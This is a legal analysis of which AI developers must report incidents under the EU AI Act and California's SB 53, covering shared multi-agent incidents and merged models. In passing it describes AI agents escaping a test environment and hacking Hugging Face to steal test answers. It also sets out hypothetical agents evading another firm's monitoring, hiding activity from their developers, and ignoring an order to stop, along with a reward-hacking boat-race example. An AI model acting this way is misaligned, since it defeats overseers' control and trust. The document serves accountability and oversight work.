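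The European Commission's draft form for Article 73 reports, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has some useful fields that the model developers' template seems to lack. One is for the reference number that the authority assigns to the incident, and another is for where else the company has reported it and under which law. An authority could give two companies the same number if it realised that their reports concerned one event.

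Otherwise the form is for one product, with a single set of boxes for the system's name, registration number and software version. The box labelled "Model" is beside those for the catalogue, serial and batch numbers, so it apparently means the product's model number. No part of the form is specifically for naming the AI model inside the system, so Firm S could complete every box without mentioning A.

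### When Article 73 will matter, and who will get the reports

Article 73 became applicable in August 2026, a date the 2026 amendment didn't change. The dates suggest that Article 73 has no systems to cover until the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest, but the amendment doesn't address this directly. The duties in Articles 25 and 26 are covered by the same postponement.

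Many systems will stay outside the rules even after that. Under the European Union's text, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. If firm S sells its control-room software in 2026 and makes only minor updates, it may never have to report under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

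The amendment also determines who receives the reports. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either category report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office then passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

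When one company supplies the model and another builds the system, as with A and firm S, national authorities normally supervise the system. An incident that involves both arrangements could therefore produce one system report in Brussels and another in, say, Madrid. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, so the Commission should eventually learn of both.

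The new rule has an exception for critical infrastructure. Even if A had built the dispatch agent itself, the national authority would supervise it under Article 75. A would still have to report to the AI Office as a model developer.

The two agents might not both count as high-risk. For electricity, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that serves as a safety component. The amendment excludes systems used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The dispatch agent would probably qualify as high-risk because it keeps power lines within their limits. The bidding agent might not, because it is used to make money from a battery and its failure would normally only lose money. So there might be a system report on A's side of the incident and none on B's.

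A's side may not have to report either. Article 73 narrows the duty to report for some systems where other EU laws already require equivalent reports. On the European Commission's reading in the draft, companies would have to report incidents with high-risk systems in electricity supply only if the incidents infringe fundamental rights. The draft's example is a system that systematically cuts off power to low-income areas. A blackout that injures two people but affects every district equally wouldn't have to be reported.

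The grid operator would instead report under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. These reports describe the disruption of a service, so they might not mention an AI model.

The draft is somewhat inconsistent, because it explains at length when a disruption of critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible enough to report within two days, but then exempts most of the systems that could cause one. Article 73(9)'s exception is also for *providers* that are subject to equivalent laws. Firm S sells software and doesn't run a grid, so an authority could argue that the exception doesn't cover it.

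### Does the draft guidance assume a single system?

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidance contains a "worrying loophole". Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on cooperation between AI systems. They object that the draft assumes each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. They want the guidance to state that unexpected behaviour can also arise from interactions between systems. One of their examples is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms began to react to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement.

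They are largely right about the examples in the draft. It illustrates indirect causation with a system that misreads a medical image, one that wrongly rates a borrower as unreliable, one that misjudges a patient's risk and one that discards good job applications. In each example, a single AI system makes an error and a person or organisation, rather than a second AI system, acts on it.

But the draft's rules cover more than its examples do. The but-for test can identify two systems as causes of the same harm, as it does in the grid case, and "unexpected system behaviour" doesn't have to start inside one system. A company that reported an interaction would be following the draft, but a company that preferred not to report could point to the examples and argue that the Commission didn't mean to cover interactions. Adding one sentence on interactions, as Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose,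 would make that argument harder to defend.

The charge about single occurrences is less convincing. The draft treats an identification system that frequently misidentifies people of certain ethnic backgrounds as a reportable infringement of fundamental rights, a harm that builds up over many separate errors. However, the draft gives no method for adding up small harms from several companies' systems.

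The critics also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers split the operation into innocent-looking tasks for its model, Claude. They argue that the draft wouldn't make this attack clearly reportable. They are probably right, but the draft covers only high-risk systems and leaves general-purpose models to Article 55. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits this case better.

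Another complaint is that the draft has no proper channel for reports from users, researchers or whistleblowers. The accompanying form does let the submitter tick "Other" instead of provider or deployer, but the guidance doesn't explain who might use this option or what would happen next.

The reporting duty in Article 73 is binding, but the guidelines only explain how the Commission interprets it, though Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected them to become legally binding in August 2026. The European Commission's consultation form, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, describes the guidelines as a first draft intended to help providers determine whether they have to report.

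The Commission doesn't appear to have published the final guidance by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that opened the consultation, invited comments until 7 November 2025. The Commission listed the guidance as still in preparation when it proposed amending the Act, and the postponement of the high-risk rules has since made the guidance much less urgent. The final text could therefore still include the critics' proposals.

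### What A and B would have to do

For now, only the model developers' duty applies to the grid case. Suppose A and B have both signed the Code. Three days after the blackout, firm S's engineers notice the repeated switching and call A to find out whether A's model is at fault, though no law requires them to call.

A now knows that its model chose the switching actions shortly before the equipment overheated. It has good reason to suspect a causal link, even if each action looks sensible on its own. Two serious injuries and €40 million of damage are enough to make this a serious incident, so A must report it within 15 days of the call.

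A would have only two days to report if the disruption of the grid was irreversible as well as serious. Power returned after six hours, which suggests it wasn't irreversible. But the European Commission's draft counts a disruption as potentially irreversible if it destroys specialised equipment that isn't readily available. If the substation needs a part that takes a year to replace, the two-day deadline could apply. For high-risk systems, the draft recommends an initial report whenever this is still unclear after two days, and A would be wise to file one too.

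In its initial report, A would give the dates, injuries and damage, name its own model, and describe how the dispatch agent and an unknown bidding agent drove each other's behaviour. A could also recommend that the AI Office contact the trader, but the Code doesn't require it to.

B has the same duty as A, because its model was just as necessary to the blackout. But nobody has called B. It has read about the outage but has no reason to connect it with one customer's battery, so it doesn't suspect that its model was involved, and its deadline hasn't started. If firm S had fixed the problem without calling A, A might be in the same position, and the AI Office would receive no report.

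Developers that haven't signed the Code are in nearly the same position, because Article 55 still applies to them. They would have more room to dispute what counts as a cause and how long they can take to report, but a developer that knew about its model's role and didn't report it would be taking a considerable risk.

Finally, suppose the AI Office follows up on A's report and contacts B two months after the blackout. B must now report within its own deadline and later submit a root cause analysis that covers its model's inputs and outputs. The Code requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but this applies only to information they have gathered. If B deleted the bidding agent's traffic after 30 days, it will have to report that its model contributed to the blackout, but its own records won't show what the model did.

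## Under SB 53, which developer must report a shared incident?

SB 53 has no rule for shared incidents either. Each developer must report a critical safety incident that pertains to one of its own frontier models, whatever other developers do, so two developers may both have to report the same event. But the law's four kinds of critical safety incident cover theft, attacks and deception much better than accidents between agents. When two companies' models cause harm just by reacting to each other, there is a good chance that neither developer has to report the incident.

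### "One or more of its frontier models"

As enacted, SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. The duty covers only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The words "one or more" cover incidents involving several of the developer's own models, but don't extend to other companies' models. The act doesn't name a lead reporter, provide for joint reports or excuse a developer because another has already reported.

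A developer must report a critical safety incident if it pertains to the developer's model. The act doesn't define "pertaining to", but in ordinary English it means little more than "relating to", which is looser than "caused by". If only developer B's model does the thing that makes an event a critical safety incident, developer A may still have to report it because A's model was also involved. On a stricter reading, A has to report only if its own model fits one of the four branches of the definition. The act provides that it should be interpreted liberally to serve its purposes, one of which is to keep the government informed of emerging risks. That favours the looser reading, but the point is unsettled.

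It is also unclear when a developer has "discovered" an incident. Under the EU's Code, a developer only has to suspect that its model contributed. SB 53 has no such standard, so a developer could argue that its 15 days don't begin until it knows both what happened and that its model was involved. The act also doesn't specify how hard a developer must look. Large frontier developers must publish and follow safety frameworks that describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they choose the method themselves.

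Only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for failing to report. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. If two developers fail to report the same incident and one has annual revenues below $500 million, that developer has broken the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it.

### Stolen or altered weights

Under the first branch, a breach of a model's weights counts only if it results in injury or death. Suppose a criminal uses an agent running on B's model to break into A's servers and steal the weights of A's model, then uses the stolen model to plan an attack that injures someone. A must report the incident once it discovers it. Nobody breached B's weights, but the agent that stole A's weights ran on B's model, so B must also report under the looser reading of "pertaining to".

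A would probably learn of the theft long before it learned of the injury, but its 15 days to report would start only when it discovered the injury. The evidence of the injury might be on the criminal's computer.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, legislators narrowed several parts of the bill to address opponents' concerns and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The act's separate whistleblower rules still use a wider version of this branch, which includes damage to property.

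### Catastrophic risk

The second branch covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two harms:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, not counting a fall in the value of shares.

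The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

1. It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
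3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

A model can materially contribute to a harm without being its main cause. SB 53 doesn't specify how large the contribution has to be. California courts face a similar question in personal injury cases, where a cause generally counts if it was a "substantial factor", meaning more than a remote or trivial one. By that standard, two models can both contribute materially to the same harm. The standard would also cover the two agents that each send a faulty command to disconnect the same substation. The but-for test in the European draft guidance works poorly in that case.

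The thresholds apply to the whole incident, not to each model's share of it. If 60 people are seriously injured and two models contributed equally, each developer has to count 60 injuries, not 30. But developers can't add up separate incidents. If two companies' agents cause three blackouts in a month and each blackout injures 20 people, none of the blackouts passes the threshold. Whether the three count as one incident is open to argument, because the act doesn't define where an incident begins and ends.

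The definition excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute. For A, B's model is other software, and vice versa. The exclusion would protect A if its model had only translated a routine message that B's agent later misused, but not merely because the harm required both models. One model's material contribution doesn't cancel the other's, so neither developer can claim the exclusion just by blaming the other.

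The list of three acts is a bigger obstacle, because a frontier model must have done one of them. Suppose a terrorist splits the work of making a weapon into harmless-looking questions and asks A's model some of them and B's model the rest. Together, the answers amount to expert-level assistance, but A and B could each argue that their own model gave no such assistance. A further exclusion may apply if similar information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. On this reading, neither developer would have to report an attack that killed more than 50 people. A court that followed the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally would probably try to avoid that result.

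The same wording can also cover a second developer. The definition mentions "a frontier model" twice, once for the model that contributes to the harm and once for the model that does one of the three acts, and they need not be the same model. For example, B's agent, with no human supervising it, might attack a hospital network using passwords that A's agent had shared in good faith. If the attack seriously harmed 60 patients, A's model would have materially contributed to the harm, and B's would have carried out the cyberattack. Read literally, the definition could cover both developers if the risk from A's model was foreseeable. A would reply that the legislature obviously meant the same model both times.

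### Loss of control

The third branch, loss of control of a frontier model, requires only one injured person, so it is the most likely to apply to an ordinary accident. But the act does not define "loss of control", so it is also unclear who must have lost control.

When only the interaction between two agents fails, there is a good argument that nobody lost control of either model. Each agent did what its user had asked and would have stopped if told to. Nobody controlled the exchange between them, but the loss-of-control branch refers to control of a model.

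The legislative history somewhat supports a broader view. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described loss of control as cases where models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". It classed these cases as malfunctions, in which a model used as intended unintentionally causes harm. In one of its examples, an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game learned to drive in circles and crash into other boats because this scored more points than winning. The system didn't resist anyone's attempt to control it. The act's wording also lends some support, since its definition of catastrophic risk uses the narrower phrase "evading the control", and courts usually assume that a legislature means different things by different words.

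Under the broader view, developers would have to report almost any injury to which an agent contributed, because agents normally work without direct human control. That is hard to reconcile with a law that the committee called "very light-touch".

In September 2026, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for recommendations on changing the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". That suggests the Governor's office thinks the current definition misses many of them. It may miss them because it requires that someone be hurt, rather than because "control" has a narrow meaning. The order also mentions agents working "at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols, but doesn't ask for a rule on agents from different companies.

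A harmful interaction alone probably isn't a loss of control of either model, but small changes in the facts could change that for only one of them. Suppose the grid operator's staff notice the switching and order the dispatch agent to stop, but it carries on. The trader notices nothing and gives the bidding agent no new instructions. The staff have then lost control of A's model, while the trader could still have stopped B's. If someone is injured as a result, A must report. B must report only if the incident also pertains to B's model.

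### Deceiving a developer

The fourth branch applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. In an article for Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply it to a breach in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. The agents ran on two models, but both were OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena go through the branch one element at a time:

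- **Deception of the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which may count as deception. But they may simply have used every means available to them, and public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This element is arguably met. The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking in a closed environment and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
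- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking abilities make an agent more dangerous, but so do most other improvements in AI. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it was a long way from the mass harm in the statute.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report. California later said that the breach didn't meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Arnold and Llerena also object more broadly that the branch depends on judgments a developer often can't make before reporting. A developer often can't tell whether its model deceived it, or whether the risk has increased, without the kind of information that incident reports are supposed to produce.

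When two developers are involved, it also matters whose monitoring the model evaded. Suppose A's agent words its messages so that B's monitoring won't flag them, and B's agent acts on them without concealing anything. A's model has deceived B, but the fourth branch refers to the controls or monitoring of "its frontier developer", and B didn't develop A's model. B's model hasn't deceived anyone. The event therefore falls outside the branch, and neither developer has to report it unless another branch applies. The phrase "the frontier developer", earlier in the same sentence of the statute, could mean any frontier developer, but the word "its" makes that reading difficult. Deceiving a customer, such as firm S or the grid operator, also falls outside the branch.

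The result changes if A's agent persuades B's agent to hide its activity from B. B's model then deceives its own developer, and B must report the incident if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A may have to report too, because the incident also pertains to A's model. If both agents hide their part from their own developers, A and B each have an incident to assess. Each might consider its own half too minor to show the increased risk, even though the two halves together would show it.

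### Reports from the public and warnings to other developers

The Cal OES portal is open to the public, so an employee of firm S, the trader or the grid operator could report the blackout even if A and B didn't. The act doesn't appear to stop A from using the public channel to report B's model.

A public report carries less weight, though. Cal OES must review reports from frontier developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. The form includes the reasons the event is a critical safety incident, and outsiders will rarely know enough about the models to give convincing ones. The act doesn't require Cal OES to pass a public report on to the developer, so the developer might never hear of it.

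D, whose model is below the threshold, could voluntarily report its part in the blackout if it learned of it.

SB 53 doesn't require one developer to tell the other about a shared incident, even when a call between them may be the quickest way to stop two agents that are still driving each other's behaviour. The 24-hour disclosure of an imminent danger goes to an authority, not to the other developer.

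Cal OES can't easily fill this gap. The act allows it and the Attorney General to send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't mention other developers. Officials could presumably contact B without showing it A's report, but the act doesn't expressly empower them to demand B's records. The act's whistleblower protections wouldn't cover an engineer at A who warned B directly, because they apply to disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside A.

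A large frontier developer could promise in its safety framework to warn other developers. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so breaking that promise could lead to a penalty. The risk of a penalty may discourage companies from making the promise.

### Reports to other states and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena. An event that fits none of the four branches of California's definition therefore won't qualify in the other two states either. If an event does qualify, each developer might have to report it to all three states, so one event involving two developers could produce six state reports, with each developer's account repeated three times. Reporting to New York or the EU's AI Office wouldn't excuse a developer from reporting to Cal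 OES, because SB 53's duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

Federal reporting could divide the record in another way. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a White House task force that told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for this. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate federal rules or guidance as an alternative if their reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. Each developer could then choose whether to comply through the federal route. If A did and B didn't, the federal government would have A's report and Cal OES would have B's. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so such a contract might excuse only one of the two developers.

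### Was SB 53 amended in 2026?

California's legislative session ended on 31 August with no apparent change to SB 53's reporting rules. The two AI safety bills that drew the most attention, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern AI auditors and independent verification, according to *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale. On 18 November, the Governor's office published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations don't change the definition unless the legislature acts on them.

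SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first due by 1 January 2027. The review doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

### The grid case in California

The blackout happened in the EU, but SB 53 doesn't limit critical safety incidents to harm in California. If A and B are based in California, the state can at least argue that it is only requiring local companies to file a report. A developer based elsewhere could object that California courts normally presume state laws don't apply to conduct outside the state.

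If the act does apply, the four branches give these results for A and B, both in the original case and in a variant where 60 people are seriously injured:

| Branch | Original case: 2 serious injuries and €40 million of damage | Variant: 60 serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | No, because nobody gained unauthorised access to A's or B's weights | No, for the same reason |
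| Catastrophic risk | No, because the harm is far below both thresholds | Probably not, because neither model did any of the three listed acts |
| Loss of control | Only on a broad reading of "control" | Only on a broad reading of "control" |
| Deception of the developer | No, because neither model deceived its developer | No, for the same reason |

The second branch would probably not apply even if the blackout had killed 60 people. That would pass the threshold of 50 people, and both models materially contributed to a single incident. But neither agent helped anyone build a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and switching load or charging a battery isn't a cyberattack. A human dispatcher who had done the same would probably have been negligent at most, and negligence isn't murder, assault, extortion or theft.

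Only the third branch could realistically apply in either version, and it doesn't depend on how many people were hurt beyond the first. Once firm S has called A, a cautious A would report. It would only have to write a short, confidential statement, and if it is a large frontier developer, it would avoid the risk of a penalty of up to $1 million. A could mention the unknown bidding agent in that statement. B would still have discovered nothing, so its 15-day reporting period wouldn't have started.

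## Who reports when the model was merged from several developers' models?

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a rule for merged models. Averaging two models takes so little computation that whoever does it probably has no duty to report under either law. In the EU, that duty probably stays with the developers of the original models, if those models are large enough. But these developers may not know the merged model exists.

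### Merging, fine-tuning and distillation

Averaging doesn't have to count both parents equally. If p and q are the matching weights in two parents, the merged weight m is:

m = λp + (1 − λ)q

The person merging the models chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 gives a plain average, and 0.7 keeps the merged model closer to the first parent. With three or more parents, each gets its own share, and the shares add up to 1.

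Fine-tuning trains one existing model further on new examples. The computation it needs grows with the model's size and the amount of new data. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. The new model contains none of the other model's weights and can have a different architecture.

The provider of a distilled model is usually easy to identify, because somebody trained it and put it on the market. A fine-tuned model has two possible providers, the original developer and the company that fine-tuned it. If a model was merged from two companies' models, the possible providers are those two companies and whoever merged the models.

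### When does a modifier become the provider?

The AI Act doesn't specify who is responsible for compliance when another company modifies a general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

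Under the guidelines, a modification indicates such a difference if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise.

Averaging takes far less compute than any of these figures. For two models with 10^12 weights each, the formula requires two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 3 × 10^12 operations in total. If the original training run took 3 × 10^25 operations, a third of that is 10^25, which is about three trillion times the compute needed for the merge.

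People often try several values of λ and keep the one that works best. Running a model of this size takes roughly 2 × 10^12 operations per token (a word or part of a word), so testing 1,000 candidate merges on a million tokens each would take about 2 × 10^21 operations. That is still only 1/5,000 of the amount needed, and these tests may not count anyway, because the guidelines exclude purely diagnostic work such as model evaluations.

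But the one-third criterion is only indicative, and the reasoning behind it doesn't suit merging. The European Commission explains that modifications typically involve training on additional data, so the compute used roughly indicates how much a model has changed. A merge uses no new data, yet it could combine one parent model's knowledge of chemistry with another's tendency to answer dangerous questions, which would change the systemic risk considerably with very little compute. Under the guidelines' underlying test, whoever made that merge could be a provider.

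Someone who wanted to avoid the duty could cite the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Neither the FAQ nor the guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

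In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. In their example, an organisation uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If the organisation isn't a provider, nobody has to assess the risks of the resulting "hate bot", because the original developer didn't do the fine-tuning. A merge could create the same gap, and the proposed test would help to close it.

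They also argue that a company should count as a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model. The Act has such a rule for high-risk systems, and they extend it to models by analogy. On that view, a firm that sold a merged model as "FirmGPT" could have a provider's duties however little computation it had used. The firm could avoid those duties by using an invented name instead of its own, so the rule would be an unreliable basis for incident reporting.

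The one-third criterion doesn't appear to have changed since July 2025. The European Commission repeated it in a later Q&A on the Act, written while the 2026 amendment was still a proposal. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the adopted amendment, lists no change to the rule on modifiers.

### Does the parents' training count?

The parents' training does count toward whether the merged model has systemic risk, which is a separate question. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a merged model's total compute includes the compute used to train the weights that were combined. If two parents each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold although each parent is below it.

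The guidelines don't explain how to count training compute when the parents share a base model, as they often do. Suppose 5 × 10^24 operations of each parent's total went into the same base. Counting the base twice gives 1.2 × 10^25, but counting it once gives 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Counting it once seems more sensible, since the base was trained only once.

A merged model above the threshold is presumed to have systemic risk, but it may have no provider with a duty to report under Article 55. In the example, neither parent model's developer has a model with systemic risk, and the person who merged the two models used far too little computation to meet the one-third criterion.

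That gap would disappear if the parents' training also counted as part of the modification. The guidelines leave room for this reading, but it is more natural to count only the modifier's own work, which also fits the Commission's statement that modifiers seldom become providers. Counting the parents' training gives odd results. If the smaller parent is treated as the original, the larger parent's training always exceeds a third of the smaller parent's, so anyone who merged two general-purpose models could become a provider. If the larger parent is the original, whether they could become a provider depends on the size of the smaller one. The guidelines refer to "the original model" in the singular and don't say how to choose between two.

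The guidelines treat distillation differently. They exclude the compute used to train the parent model but include the compute used to generate any training data that isn't public. A developer could therefore distil a very capable model and stay below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg would treat the distilled model as having its parent's capabilities unless there was evidence that it didn't.

If one company merges several versions descended from the same large training run, the Commission treats the result as the same model, so there is still one provider. If several organisations develop a model together as a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. A merge of downloaded weights differs from a consortium because the original models' developers haven't agreed to develop anything together.

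### How does SB 53 count a merge?

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which stops a company from splitting a large run into stages to stay below the threshold. The rule is less clear when the preceding model belongs to another company. On a broad reading, the original run counts no matter who carried it out, so a merged model with a parent above 10^26 operations is also a frontier model. On a narrow reading, only the modifying developer's own compute counts.

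The person who merged the models probably isn't a frontier developer. SB 53's definition covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and someone who averages two downloaded models has used only about 3 × 10^12 operations.

A court would have to decide that using finished weights counts as using the computing power that produced them before it could attribute the parent models' compute to the person who merged them. SB 53's instruction to interpret it liberally gives this argument some support. But its findings also mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, and the argument could make a hobbyist who merged two downloaded models a frontier developer.

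The developer of a parent model must report a critical safety incident if the parent is above the threshold and the incident pertains to it. An incident with a merged model arguably pertains to the parent, because the parent's weights helped produce the output. SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or "combination with other software", so the legislature evidently expected other people to alter released models. The developer could reply that the merged model is a different model and that the duty covers only "its frontier models".

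The parent model's licence might also matter, because SB 53's provision on stolen or altered weights covers only unauthorised changes, and a merge is authorised if the licence allows modification. If the licence forbids modification, the parent's developer might have to report a merge that led to an injury, although a court could decide that the provision covers only tampering with the developer's own copy.

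### Can a developer recognise its weights in a merged model?

Anyone with the weights of the merged model and both parents can easily check for a plain average. Rearranging the formula gives m − q = λ(p − q), so the difference between the merged weight and the second parent's weight must always be the same fraction of the difference between the two parents' weights. For example, if the parents differ by 0.10, −0.04 and 0.02 at three positions, and the merged model differs from the second parent by 0.06, −0.024 and 0.012, the fraction is 0.6 each time. The same fraction across a trillion weights couldn't be a coincidence. Rounding or later fine-tuning would blur the pattern but probably not hide it completely.

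A developer that doesn't have the other parent model can still compare how its own model and the merged model each differ from their shared base model. But the developer needs the merged model's weights to do this, and a company that runs the merged model on its own servers has no reason to send them.

Without the weights, the developer has to rely on weaker evidence. It could train its model before release to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on a suspected descendant. Merging may weaken or erase this fingerprint, and many products don't let outsiders enter a prompt. Model-sharing platforms let people who upload a merged model list its parents, but the developer can't use these lists to trace a model that nobody uploads.

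The best record of a merge is usually its recipe, which gives the exact parent versions and the value of λ. Whoever made the merge may have kept the recipe, but the original developer normally won't have a copy. The Act's documentation rules mainly require model providers to give information to the companies that build on their models, not the other way around. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more generally in *Regulating AI Agents* that duties based on providers' disclosures don't adequately deal with responsibility spread over many parties.

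Even a complete merge recipe can prove only that a parent model's weights are in the merged model, not that they caused the harm. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the unmodified model so that investigators can test whether it produces the same bad output. If it doesn't, they consider it reasonable to blame the modification. When there are two parent models, this reasoning can clear both developers and leave only the person who merged the models to blame.

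Under the but-for test in the Commission's draft guidance, both parent models count as causes if each handles the input correctly alone, because removing either one from the merge would have prevented the failure. Neither counts if both fail alone, because the failure would still have happened with either one removed. Signatories of the Code don't have to settle whether their model was a cause before reporting, since reasonable suspicion is enough.

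### C, D and firm S in the grid case

Suppose training C's model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and training D's took 6 × 10^24. Both companies started from the same lightly trained public base, and each finished model has 10^12 weights. Firm S merged the two models with λ = 0.6 in favour of C's, then used the merged model to summarise alarms.

Firm S's 3 × 10^12 operations are far below a third of either parent's compute. D's whole training run used only 5% of C's compute, so counting it as a modification of C's model wouldn't meet the one-third criterion either. Firm S would meet it only if C's training counted as a modification of D's model. Firm S would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk and have to notify the Commission within two weeks and report serious incidents. Keeping the weights on its own servers wouldn't exempt it, because it uses the model to provide a product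 to customers.

| Possible reporter | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer C | Probably, once it suspects that its weights contributed | Probably not, because dropping a warning is hardly a loss of control |
| Developer D | No, because its model is below the threshold | No, for the same reason |
| Firm S, which merged the models | Probably not, because the merge took too little compute | No, because it never used 10^26 operations |
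| Firm S, which built the system | Not under Article 73 before December 2027, and perhaps not then | No, because the act has no duty for system builders |

C's duty under the AI Act is open to dispute. The best argument for it is that C is still the provider of the weights it released if firm S hasn't become the provider of a new model. The European Commission justifies the modifier's duties partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications, which implies that the original provider remains responsible for smaller ones. C would answer that it never developed or released the merged model, and that 40% of each averaged weight came from D's model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on the point.

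C's terms of release could shift the duty to firm S. If C first supplied its model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU, then under the guidelines a company that built the model into a product for the EU market would count as the model's provider. Firm S could then have to report as the provider of C's model, even though the merge itself didn't make it a provider.

The outcome would be less certain if a hobbyist had merged the two models and put the new model online for firm S to download. Supplying a model counts as placing it on the market only if it's done in the course of a commercial activity, so the hobbyist probably wouldn't be a provider even if the modification were much larger. If the hobbyist hadn't listed the models they merged, firm S might not know what they were, and then it couldn't tell C about the incident.

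In the original case, firm S has the recipe, the merged weights and the messages that the summariser condensed. It could send them to C, whose engineers could confirm the merge and test C's model on the same alarms. C would then have grounds to suspect that its model contributed, and its deadline under the Code would start. But neither law requires firm S to contact C. If firm S just replaces the summariser, nobody will report the merged model's part in the blackout unless A happens to mention it in its own report.

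## What did developers report in 2025 and 2026?

The public learned about the best-known AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 mainly from developers' announcements, victims and outside researchers. In the cases below, authorities have confirmed only one formal report, which OpenAI sent to the European Commission about a German-language wiki its agents had taken over. That case and every other well-documented one involved a single developer's models. There is only thin evidence of incidents involving several developers' models.

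"None known" in the table means that no report is publicly known. A developer may still have reported an incident, because SB 53 reports are confidential and the Commission gave few details even about the report it confirmed.

| Case | Whose models | Harm | Who found it | Contact with authorities | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Anthropic's | Attackers targeted 30 organisations, including government agencies | Anthropic | Anthropic worked with authorities it didn't name; no AI Act report known | Anthropic's published account |
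| German wiki, spring 2026 | OpenAI's | Agents occupied the site for two months; no measurable harm shown | Outside researchers | OpenAI filed an EU report on an undisclosed date | The researchers' findings, press reports and OpenAI's confirmation |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | OpenAI's (two models) | Intrusion into production systems; theft of some private data and code | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models | OpenAI told the Commission before going public; Cal OES said the breach was below SB 53's threshold | Statements from both companies, a technical report and an outside review |
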